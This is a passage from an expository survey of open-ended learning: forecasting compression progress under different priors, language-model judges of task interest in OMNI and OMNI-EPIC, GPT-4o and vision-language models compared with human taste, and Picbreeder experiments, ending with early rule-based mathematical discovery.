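The forecast depends on a prior, an assumption about which data the learner is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three, using the image of a monkey at a keyboard. The length prior assumes the monkey typed the data directly. The algorithmic prior assumes it typed a program, which then produced the data. The speed prior also assumes it typed a program, but treats slow programs as less likely.

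For example, suppose the shortest description so far is 1,000 bits long, and the search has covered models of up to 200 bits without recent progress.

| Prior | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected final description if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Halves with each bit of stagnation | About 998 bits |
| Algorithmic | Halves too, but is about 800 times as high | About 600 bits |
| Speed | Close to zero | About 600 bits |

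Expected progress, which combines the chance and size of a breakthrough, is about 160,000 times as large under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. A learner therefore gains much more from persisting in a world where simple causes produce complicated appearances. Under the speed prior, a learner should assume it would already have found any pattern worth finding.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that none of these priors describes nature very closely. In biology or the weather, each discovery tends to reveal more puzzles, and they expect a long history of steady progress to be a better sign of further progress than one recent success. Nobody has yet found a prior with this property.

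They also consider the objection that their forecast ignores content. A mathematician judges a problem partly by the familiar kinds of structure she recognises in it, not only by how recently it yielded something. They reply that recognising content amounts to choosing a better prior. The prior for noise should expect progress to end early, while the prior for a mathematical proof should expect many more drops in the curve. This seems right, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the prior. The curve alone is a guide for a learner that knows nothing about its subject, and most learners worth building will have some prior knowledge.

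### Running every small program

The theory converts bits into running time with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before halting. It grows faster than anything a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore checked whether the same pattern appears at realistic running times, in three very simple kinds of computer:

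- 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete the first two letters of a word and add letters to its end according to a rule (about 120 million programs).
- Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours (about 34 million).
- Brainfuck, a programming language with eight one-character instructions, of which they used seven (about 2.3 billion).

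All three can carry out any computation given unlimited memory. The researchers ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps and grouped programs that produced the same output. For each output, they could then see how the shortest available program shrank as the time limit rose, and how much more it would shrink after a given period without progress.

In all three systems, the average remaining progress dwindled as the period without progress grew, and it was highest under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, it was higher than the theory predicts, most noticeably in Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

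This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on impossible running times. But the programs were tiny, with at most 11 instructions in Brainfuck and starting patterns of at most 25 cells in Rule 110, and none of the experiments involved a neural network. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that training a network traces a similar curve, with training steps as the effort and sudden drops where the network learns a regularity. They think it is reasonable to assume that a good learner stays close to the theoretical best, but they don't test this.

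### Working with quantities nobody can compute

No general method can find the shortest program for any piece of data. A real compressor gives only an upper limit on that program's length, so a practical system measures progress relative to the compressor it has. For a neural network, one can estimate the total description length by adding up the prediction loss on each example, measured before training on that example.

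If a learner shortens its description of the data by 1,600 bits, it has made real progress, however short the shortest possible program is. But if it makes no progress, it can't tell whether there is no pattern or whether it has failed to find one. Television static generated by a short random-number program would look just like true static, although a few lines of code could reproduce every picture. An encrypted book also looks random without the key. A learner that seeks compression progress therefore can't be sure that there is no pattern left to find, so it needs a rule for when to give up.

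Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest recording how recently each topic yielded substantial progress and favouring the topics with the most recent progress. This rule takes little computation and needs no human data, but it is still some way from a working system, and no one has shown that it beats the older practice of following the largest gains. Momennejad and Raileanu similarly complain that theories of curiosity in general explain well why discovery continues but often lack a concrete architecture that engineers could build.

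### Endless progress on things nobody values

Even a machine that forecast its compression progress perfectly could keep making progress on things that few people find interesting. It could invent grids of coloured cells like Rule 110, each with its own update rule, and look for regularities in how they behave. There is no limit to the number of such rules, and many of the grids would contain real patterns that took effort to find, so the machine could go on shortening its descriptions forever. A mathematician might enjoy the first few hundred grids, but hardly anyone would care about the rest, even though the machine would still be learning by any of the measures above.

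Schmidhuber deliberately keeps interest separate from external reward. He assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with predicting the future and solving other problems, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. This assumption is plausible for a robot that has to live in the world it studies, but much weaker for a machine that can invent its own worlds, because what it learns there need not apply anywhere else.

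The game experiments may make the problem look smaller than it is. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did well partly because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so finding new things also earned points. In games where exploring had little to do with scoring, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. A learner in a world that people have arranged for it benefits from some of their judgement, but a system that generates its own tasks needs another source of that judgement. OMNI, for instance, uses learning progress to find tasks that an agent can learn, then uses a language model to pick out the ones worth learning.

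## Language models as judges of what is interesting: OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

The Minecraft agent that followed learning progress worked through 107 human-written tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered what happens when most of the tasks on such a list are filler. They released their method, OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

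OMNI addresses the problem of the silverware-arranging robot, which can go on learning dull tasks forever. People can recognise an interesting task without a formula for interest, and Zhang and colleagues rely on this ability instead of writing another formula. They compare it to Justice Potter Stewart's remark in an American obscenity case, "I know it when I see it". A language model trained on human writing should be able to imitate this judgement, and they call a foundation model used this way a "model of interestingness".

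### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI decides how often an agent practises each task on a list. At regular intervals during training, it does the following:

1. Test the agent on every task and calculate its learning progress, the recent change in its success rate.
2. Convert learning progress into sampling rates, so that the agent practises most where its success rate is changing fastest.
3. Use a language model to sort the tasks into interesting and boring.
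4. Multiply the rates of the boring tasks by 0.001.
5. Rescale all the rates so that they add up to 1.

The first step includes a correction for luck, because an agent that acts at random will sometimes complete an easy task:

adjusted success = (agent's success − random success) / (1 − random success)

If random actions succeed 60 per cent of the time and the agent succeeds 80 per cent, the agent's adjusted success rate is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 50 per cent. The method used in Minecraft gives extra weight to tasks with low success rates, so without this correction it gives too little weight to tasks that the agent hasn't learned but sometimes completes by chance.

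Step 3 sorts the tasks in rounds. The program first labels the task with the highest success rate interesting, without using the model. It then sends the model a prompt that lists this task as one the agent does well, followed by all the unsorted tasks, and has the model pick out the interesting ones. Any task the model doesn't pick goes into the boring set. The program then labels the remaining task with the highest success rate interesting, adds it to the prompt and queries the model again, until every task is sorted.

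In the first round of an invented example with four tasks, "collect wood" joins the set of interesting tasks and the model rejects "collect 2 wood" as a repeat. The pickaxe and diamond tasks join the set in later rounds.

| Task | Success rate | Rate from learning progress | Judgement | After step 4 | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 90% | 0.15 | Interesting | 0.15 | 25% |
| Collect 2 wood | 70% | 0.40 | Boring | 0.0004 | 0.07% |
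| Make a wooden pickaxe | 20% | 0.30 | Interesting | 0.30 | 50% |
| Collect a diamond | 0% | 0.15 | Interesting | 0.15 | 25% |

With learning progress alone, the agent would spend 40 per cent of its practice on collecting a second piece of wood, the task it is improving at fastest, whereas with OMNI it spends half its practice on the pickaxe. "Interesting" is used narrowly here to mean roughly "different enough from the tasks the agent does better at", so a task the agent has already mastered can still count as interesting.

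### Three tests

The first test used GPT-3 as the judge and took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival parts of the game and kept 15 tasks, such as collecting coal and making an iron sword, which they treated as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which were the same tasks with numbers attached, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 "extremely challenging" dummy tasks, on which the program always gave the agent a success rate of zero.

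The second test used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. Its 1,364 tasks were sequences of one to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. GPT-4 was the judge.

The third test took place in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, and had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 received a list of what the agent could and couldn't do, proposed three new tasks at a time, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one case the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

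The researchers compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. They ran each method ten times, and the table gives the medians. They counted a task as learned when its success rate reached 20 per cent in the first two tests and 60 per cent in the kitchen.

| | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
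| Crafter: interesting and boring tasks learned, out of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, out of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The second row is the most surprising, because OMNI's agents rarely practised the boring tasks yet learned more of them than the agents that followed learning progress alone. This is probably because advanced tasks in Crafter require doing simple ones many times. An agent that learns to make iron tools has to keep gathering wood and stone, so it learns many of the numerical repeats without practising them separately.

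In BabyAI, OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but only to eight out of 1,364. The kitchen result is hard to interpret. The competing methods drew their tasks from random sequences of up to ten conditions, such as breaking an egg and then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most of these were too difficult. GPT-4 was asked for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, so OMNI's lead may have come largely from GPT-4's judgment of what the agent could learn.

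### What the language model had to recognise

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting and made boring ones by adding numbers to them. They then compared GPT-3 with an "oracle", a program that used their own division, and found almost no difference in the results. So GPT-3 could recover the researchers' division, but this is weak evidence about what people in general find interesting, because the standard was the researchers' own list rather than a survey.

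The prompts also gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 a lot of help. The Crafter prompt contained three solved examples. In one, the agent can already collect wood, and the answers mark "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring but "make 2 wood pickaxe" as interesting. The BabyAI examples stated outright that recombinations of mastered tasks are not interesting. A model could do well on either test by following the examples, even if it had learned nothing about what people find interesting. Only the kitchen prompt contained no examples.

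In a control experiment, the researchers replaced GPT-3 with a simpler program that grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions and kept one task from each group as interesting. The program did as well as GPT-3, which showed that the numerical repeats were easy to spot.

The OMNI paper then added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", and GPT-3 did significantly better than the simpler program on this larger set. The simpler program could treat a long compound as newer than "collect coal", although an agent that can already do both halves has little to learn from the whole. In these shorter runs, OMNI's agents learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks, and agents that followed learning progress alone learned 9. This test is stronger evidence for GPT-3's judgement than the main experiment, because the solved examples in the Crafter prompt include repeats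 but no compounds.

In another variation, the researchers gave every task five extra names, so that "gather wood" and "collect wood", for example, meant the same thing. GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, as most people would. This was a mistake, because the agent didn't know English and had to learn each name separately. OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 for the oracle. When the researchers added a note to the prompt saying that the agent didn't understand synonyms, the total rose to 393.

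Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to language-model judges because such judges estimate what a human would want to learn next. The synonyms illustrate this, since GPT-3's answer was right for someone who reads English but not for the agent. Adding one sentence to the prompt fixed the error, but the researchers knew what to write because they had built the tasks and had an oracle for comparison. A system that invents its own tasks would have no oracle. Zhang and colleagues report early signs of a remedy. When given the agent's success rates, both GPT-3 and GPT-4 detected that it performed differently on the synonyms and revised their judgements.

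The Crafter and BabyAI task lists also never changed, so nothing in these experiments could search for tasks that GPT-3 or GPT-4 would overrate. Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply if someone trains a task generator to score well with the judge. They suggest regularly retraining the judge on new human ratings, much as developers use human feedback to train chatbots.

### OMNI-EPIC: tasks written as code

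OMNI could choose only among tasks that its simulated worlds already allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR in 2025) partly removed this limit by having a language model write each environment as a Python program. "EPIC" stands for "Environments Programmed in Code". The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive forwards and backwards, turn and jump.

The system starts with three task descriptions and keeps an archive with no maximum size. It repeats these steps:

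1. Pick a task from the archive at random and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including ones the robot failed to learn. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
2. A language model writes the code for the task, including the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code fails to compile, the model gets the error message and up to five tries at fixing it.
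3. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it judges the task uninteresting, the program discards it.
4. The robot trains on the task, starting from the neural network that mastered the most similar earlier task.
5. A success detector, which is another piece of code that the language model writes, checks whether the robot has done what the description asked. If not, the model revises the environment and the robot tries again. After a set number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

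In OMNI-EPIC, the model that proposes interesting tasks is given only a small part of the archive, so a second step checks whether each proposed task is interesting. Faldor and colleagues compare this to research, where a scientist gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the second check rejected one proposal. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system combined them into a single bridge, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot couldn't get through a field of randomly placed obstacles, the system wrote an easier version with the obstacles in a grid.

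A longer run of 200 iterations produced more ambitious tasks, including robot football and a search for a person in a two-storey building. To save computation, the researchers did not train the robot in this run and assumed it would succeed at every task. The run therefore shows what tasks the system could propose, but not whether the robot could learn them.

A task's code can also be simpler than its description. One task from the long run is described as clearing 15 pieces of debris from a building site and putting each one in the correct bin. In the published code, the bins are solid blocks. A piece counts as picked up once the robot has touched it, and as placed once it then touches its block. Anyone judging the task by its description would be judging a richer task than the one the robot would practise.

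### Measuring the variety

Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one without the requests for interesting tasks and the checks on whether tasks were interesting. Their first measure was cell coverage. They converted the description and code of every task into a list of numbers, reduced each list to a point on a flat map, divided the map into a grid, and counted the cells that contained at least one task. The full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version across three runs of each version.

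This supports the claim that asking for interesting tasks leads to more varied ones. It doesn't show that the extra variety is worth having, since a pointless task can also fill a cell if it differs from the rest.

The second measure, ANNECS-OMNI, extends ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of suitably difficult courses that an agent eventually solved. It counts a task only if a foundation model also classifies it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. The full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions over five runs each, and its count was still rising when the runs ended.

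This measure is partly circular, because a system that uses a language model to select interesting tasks is likely to score well when a foundation model judges the results. If both models overrate the same kinds of tasks, the count will keep rising however dull the tasks become.

Faldor and colleagues also ran a study with 50 people, but it tested the success detector and did not measure whether the tasks were worth setting. People's judgements of whether the robot had completed a task matched the detector's output 72.7 per cent of the time. That is quite a lot of disagreement, given that the detector determines which tasks enter the archive as learned. The researchers also built a game in which a person drives the robot through the generated tasks. The game would make it convenient to test the judge by asking players which levels they found interesting and comparing their answers with the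 model's.

### Comparing GPT-4o with people

Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, made a direct comparison of this kind, but with photographs. They asked the same questions about 1,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr to paid online workers and to GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images.

The researchers first showed people and GPT-4o one picture at a time and asked whether it was interesting. The answers were almost useless because both said yes to nearly everything. Next, the researchers asked which picture was more interesting in each of 2,500 pairs. Five people judged each pair, and GPT-4o judged it in both orders. In 36 per cent of the pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever picture came second. The researchers discarded those pairs and kept the other 1,599.

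| Pairs of pictures | GPT-4o agrees with the majority of people |
|---|---|
| All the pairs they kept | 66.2% |
| Pairs on which at least four of the five people agreed | 73.8% |
| Pairs on which people were split three to two | 56.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. If the discarded pairs count as guesses, GPT-4o's overall agreement drops to about 60 per cent.

A small model trained on some of people's choices predicted their other choices correctly only 77.5 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o may not be far below the practical limit. But it also did not do much better than far cruder methods. Where people largely agreed, choosing the picture with more comments on Flickr matched their choice 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also agreed slightly more often with a program that rates beauty than with people.

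GPT-4o also seemed to have a single taste. Abdullahu and Grabner instructed it to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. After they removed the pairs affected by picture order, all eight versions gave identical answers on the remaining 116. People varied much more. In the main study, at least four out of five people agreed on only 56.3 per cent of the pairs.

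These percentages don't carry over to OMNI, because an interesting photograph is one that catches the eye, while an interesting task is supposed to be worth learning. But the problems with the questions might carry over. OMNI-EPIC's second check is a yes-or-no question, and the model rejected only one of the 23 proposals in the run described above. Either the proposals were good or the model approves almost anything. Having it choose between two tasks, presented in both orders, would help to distinguish these explanations.

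### What later systems have done with the idea

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC are early work, and they use language models that are several generations old. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like the one with synonyms, but they wouldn't fix a test in which the researchers supply the answers or another model marks the results.

AC/DC, the 2026 system that evolves language models, uses its judge more narrowly, only to decide whether a proposed task is new enough. The evolving models' own results determine whether the task is solvable. These two criteria are easier to check than whether a task is interesting, but they bring back the old problem of tasks that are new, solvable and dull.

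A language model can judge whether a task is interesting before the learner trains on it, which is a practical advantage over measuring learning progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also want a judgment in advance, but they would base it on a forecast of the machine's own progress instead of a human standard.

In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) propose models that would identify "valuable unknowns" for themselves, form and test explanations, and use each confirmed finding to look for new problems. This goes further than OMNI, whose judge selects practice tasks for a separate learner. For now, Yang and colleagues are inviting scientists to bring them open problems "with real scientific value", so people still choose at least some of the problems.

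## Picbreeder with human users and with AI models in their place

OMNI uses a language model to imitate people's sense of what is interesting. Picbreeder offers a way to check such an imitation, because its visitors ran an open-ended search themselves and left a record of which picture evolved from which. In 2026, researchers repeated the experiment with AI models in place of the visitors.

### How people bred pictures

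Picbreeder, the picture-breeding website from Stanley's laboratory, opened to the public in August 2007 and ran until about 2016. Each batch held 15 pictures, and visitors could pick more than one as parents (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). They could also start from a picture someone else had published to the shared archive, which the researchers call branching.

The site stored each picture as a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. To draw the picture, the program gave the network each pixel's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre, and the network returned the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

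These networks combine simple functions, such as sine waves and bell curves. If a dot's brightness is e<sup>−x²</sup>, a bell curve, then dots at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 both get a brightness of 0.78, so the left half of the picture mirrors the right. Anything the network computes from that bell curve alone will be symmetrical too. A sine wave gives stripes. NEAT, the method from the maze experiments, evolved the networks, so they started small and grew.

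By August 2010, visitors had published more than 7,500 pictures, 88 per cent of them branched from other pictures. A session lasted only about 20 generations, but the average published picture had about 150 generations behind it, because branching let people continue a lineage after others had stopped.

Secretan and colleagues also evolved some networks by choosing parents at random. The resulting images had more structure than static, but none looked like anything familiar. So the faces, fish and landscapes in the archive depended on what people chose.

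People's ratings only partly predicted which pictures would have top-rated children. A top-rated picture had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general. But most top-rated pictures had parents that weren't top-rated, so an archive that kept only top-rated pictures would have lost those parents.

The archive also disproportionately reflects the taste of a few people. The site had about 500 registered users at the time, and one of them had published over 2,500 pictures, roughly a third of the total. The researchers who built the site had published another 827.

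### The car and the skull

Stanley's most famous Picbreeder picture is a car. He was playing with the site in 2007 when an alien turned into a race car, according to Quanta Magazine (2019). The University of Central Florida (2015) reports that he had branched from an alien face bred by another user and intended to breed more alien faces. "I was not trying to breed a car", he recalled, and the result bothered him because it contradicted what he had learned about how people achieve things.

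Other pictures have similar histories. The ancestors of a well-known skull picture look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, among other things. In his talk slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley draws the general lesson that stepping stones almost never look like what they lead to.

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend their case against ambitious goals to society, including education and science funding. They argue instead for collecting things that are interesting in their own right.

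Picbreeder's family trees alone are weaker evidence than they seem that having a goal gets in the way of a search. Every lineage began with a simple pattern that didn't look like a car or a skull, so the history of any complicated picture would include ancestors that don't resemble it. Testing whether a goal gets in the way requires running the search with one.

### Aiming at pictures people had already found

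Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve six Picbreeder pictures again, using the same kind of network and the same evolutionary method as the site. This time a program, rather than users, chose the parents by how closely each candidate matched the target picture. They made 20 attempts at each target.

| Target | Generations it took on Picbreeder | Successful attempts, out of 20 | Functions in the original network | Average functions in the successful copies |
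|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 20.3 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 9 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 25 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 23 | – |

The skull's lineage took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures in all. Every automated attempt failed, though each ran for up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures, or 4.5 million in all.

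Woolley and Stanley argue that the program would have done worse with a better measure of similarity. The person who bred the eye passed through about seven generations that looked nothing like an eye, and an accurate measure would have rejected all of them. When the automated search succeeded, it had typically built the picture patch by patch, which explains why its networks were so large.

But the comparison is somewhat unfair to goal-directed search, because the program had to reach one particular skull, while people on the site could count anything interesting as a success. If Picbreeder started over, nobody would expect its users to breed the same skull. Woolley and Stanley largely accept this. They say re-evolving the skull on purpose is virtually impossible even for a person, and the site's real achievement is consistently producing interesting pictures.

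So the experiment is good evidence that resemblance to the target is a bad guide for this kind of search, but it doesn't show that people could have reached the targets any better. Other researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of search. For example, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) adds novelty search to a person's own choices.

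### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, can copy Picbreeder's pictures almost perfectly. It repeatedly adjusts the network's connection weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, to reduce the error in its output. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, used gradient descent to find out whether two networks that draw the same picture also work in the same way.

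They started with the skull's original network, rearranged into layers without changing what it computes. They then made a second network with the same layout and random weights, and trained it to match the original's colour at every point. The two skulls look identical.

Each neuron's output can be drawn as a picture, so the researchers could inspect every step. In the original network, the left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, none of the 12 layers before the output is symmetrical, and the neurons show a disorderly patchwork.

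The researchers also varied the weights one at a time. In the original network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the copy, every weight they changed distorted the skull in a meaningless way. They say the original has a "unified factored representation", in which the network stores each feature once and keeps separate features apart, while the copy has a "fractured entangled representation".

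This matters for an open-ended search because each new picture comes from altering an old one. Altering the original skull could produce many other faces, while most changes to the copy would spoil it. A judge that looked only at the finished pictures would rate the two equally, even though the original is a much better stepping stone to new pictures.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors first became symmetrical, then looked like a face, and then like a skull, so each new feature built on the last. They suggest that people favour regular patterns early on, partly because they find them beautiful. They also distinguish a good representation from a short one. The shortest description of one skull might include no way to open its mouth, so searching only for compression could miss what makes the original network useful.

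NEAT grows networks gradually, which may also explain some of the difference. But Woolley and Stanley's automated search also used NEAT, and its networks were bloated, which suggests that having a target caused at least some of the harm.

Later work complicates the picture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that gradient descent can also produce well-organised networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast as in the skull for a butterfly, whose original network has simple, symmetrical patterns inside. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses such pairs to test the practical consequences, and its title claims an advantage for the Picbreeder kind. (Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones.)

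Kumar and colleagues worry that large language models may be fractured in the same way. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. This may mean that its arithmetic had become unified, or only that it had seen more examples, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. The evidence for language models is much weaker than for the skull. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that training on many skulls instead of one might be enough to teach a network symmetry.

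### Replacing the users

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) and had vision-language models, which handle both images and text, choose the pictures in place of human users. For comparison, they used 9,758 pictures that people had published on the original site, along with each picture's ancestry.

At the start of a session, a model gets a sample of 100 pictures from the shared archive, split equally among top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and random ones. It either branches from one of them or starts from scratch. It then selects parents from sets of 15 pictures for 20 generations and publishes one picture with a title. Fresh copies of the model, with no memory of earlier sessions, rate pictures from 1 to 5.

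The default model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to the current turn and the one before. Each run had 2,000 sessions, each of which produced one picture. The researchers ran each setting six times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

They used four measures to compare the archives:

- Semantic recall is how well the archive covers a list of 1,824 common objects. A trained model places words and pictures in the same mathematical space, and the program finds the picture closest to each object's name. (The paper describes adding up distances, which would make a low score better, but it treats high scores as better, so the published figures are presumably similarities.)
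- Visual coverage is how widely the pictures are spread out. The program picks 100 pictures that are far apart, then finds how large a circle it must draw around each one so that the circles take in the whole archive.
- Semantic coverage is the same calculation for one-sentence captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for the pictures.
- Tree balance is how evenly the family tree branches. It is low when a few favourites have most of the descendants.

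As a simplified example of coverage, suppose four pictures lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the program picks two representatives instead of 100. It picks the pictures at 0 and 10, and needs a radius of 2 to reach the others. If the middle two were near-copies of the first, at 0.1 and 0.2, a radius of 0.2 would be enough. Near-duplicates therefore add little to the score.

| | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
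|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The default model came close to people on recall, so it could steer the search towards recognisable objects. But it did barely better than random choice on both coverage measures. Tree balance is harder to interpret because a high score isn't always good. Random choice scored highest on this measure because it involves no preferences.

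### Favourites and small steps

The default model often published dozens of trivial variations on one picture. Foxes and fishbones were common in some archives. The model also kept branching from the same few pictures. It did so even when a random process made all the selections within each session and the model only chose where to branch and rated the results. Tree balance in that setup was still only 0.275.

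Earle and colleagues also compared the ancestry of two similar cars. The human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model's lineage went from an abstract bird to a car seat, then through other car parts (a dashboard and a hood ornament) to a car. This is only one pair of lineages, but it fits the researchers' general impression that people take bigger leaps between published pictures. The model's smaller leaps don't seem to be due to a lack of time, because the median human session lasted 11 generations and the model always had 20, although a few people continued for hundreds.

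Replacing the model's choice with a random action a quarter of the time raised visual coverage from 0.614 to 0.638 and semantic coverage from 0.696 to 0.717, with no loss of recall. More randomness made the pictures less recognisable.

More memory mostly didn't help, although a model with no access to earlier turns published many duplicates, and access to one earlier turn improved every score except tree balance. With access to ten turns, recall fell from 0.087 to 0.079 and visual coverage fell to 0.512, and several archives filled up with nearly identical views of soda cans from above. When the model could see the whole session, coverage recovered to about the default level, but in those runs the model was also instructed to avoid redundant pictures, which may explain the recovery.

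Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro and tended to repeat mushroom-like shapes. Smaller Gemini models drifted towards busy abstract patterns, and two Qwen models produced almost nothing else. Comparing a few models can't establish a trend, but these results count against assuming that a generally more capable model will have better taste.

### A thousand personalities

Picbreeder's visitors disagreed about what was interesting, whereas every session of the default run used the same model with the same instructions. Earle and colleagues tried to imitate human variety by having a language model write 1,000 personality traits and starting each session with one drawn at random. One trait was to act like a child collecting shiny pebbles, and another was to look for a visual representation of jealousy.

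Ten personalities were too few because they divided the archive into territories. One that was looking for the red of terracotta clay filled its territory with plain red squares. With 1,000 personalities, the model in any one session was unlikely to find a picture in the sample that suited its personality, so it usually had to build on one that a different personality had made. Earle and colleagues suspect that this encourages bolder steps.

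Diversity scores rose sharply, and semantic coverage reached 0.734, within the margin of error of the human archive's 0.730. But 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures were noisy, mostly grey patterns that nobody could identify. Such patterns were rare in other settings.

The noise probably inflated the score. A captioning model has to say what each pattern shows, and if it describes similar patterns differently, the program counts them as different in meaning. (The image classifier behind Innovation Engines had a related problem with unrecognisable pictures.) Earle and colleagues propose captioning the same picture several times to see whether the descriptions agree. Until someone does this, the score of 0.734 is poor evidence that the models matched people.

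### A skull without human users

One of the smaller Gemini models also bred a skull, cruder than the one on Picbreeder. Earle and colleagues repeated the test of changing the weights one at a time in the network that generates the picture. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly remained a skull, unlike the copy trained by gradient descent. But changing a single weight never opened the mouth or closed an eye.

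This suggests that a reasonably well-organised network doesn't require human taste. It may not require the model's taste either, because the method of evolution could be responsible for the organisation. To tell whether taste or method is responsible, researchers would need to compare skulls that evolved by the same method under different kinds of judge.

### How far to trust the comparison

Earle and colleagues write that the human archive is "instinctively" more evocative and diverse, and they designed their measures to capture that impression. No independent human judges took part. Trained models computed three of the four measures. For semantic coverage, the same model that bred the pictures in the default runs also wrote the captions.

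The instructions may also have narrowed the search by giving the model the goal of evolving images that resembled "familiar real-world objects". Picbreeder's visitors had no such goal, and by Stanley and Lehman's argument, giving the models one should make them worse at finding stepping stones. A model told only to follow whatever it found interesting might have taken bigger leaps or produced more noise.

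Scale could also matter, since the runs were only about a fifth as long as the human record. The researchers mostly varied one setting at a time, so nobody knows how 1,000 personalities would do with some randomness added. There is also only one human archive, and a second one, with a different handful of enthusiasts, might have scored quite differently.

The repetition and favouritism are more convincing than the exact scores, because they are visible in the pictures and family trees. They show that these models, with these instructions, could recognise a promising picture but were slow to leave it for something else. To find out whether the models' archives are less interesting than the human one, people would need to compare them without knowing which is which. Such a study would probably cost far less than the roughly $150,000 that Earle and colleagues spent running the models.

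## What mathematicians find interesting and how well programs predict it

It is hard to judge how well a model chooses between a picture of a skull and one of a butterfly, because nobody can prove that either is better. Truth and interest are easier to separate in mathematics. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, accepts a proof that every even number above 7 is also above 6 just as it accepts a proof of a famous theorem. A program could print true statements like that one forever and mathematicians would want almost none of them, so if its output is true but worthless, the fault is in how it chooses which statements to print.

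### Rules written by hand

Douglas Lenat's AM, from the 1970s, was an early program that tried to select interesting mathematics. According to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025), it used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for concepts and conjectures in elementary set theory and number theory. AM started from ideas about sets and reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After that it found little of value. Lenat thought that the heuristics he had written for sets were poor guides to the new concepts.

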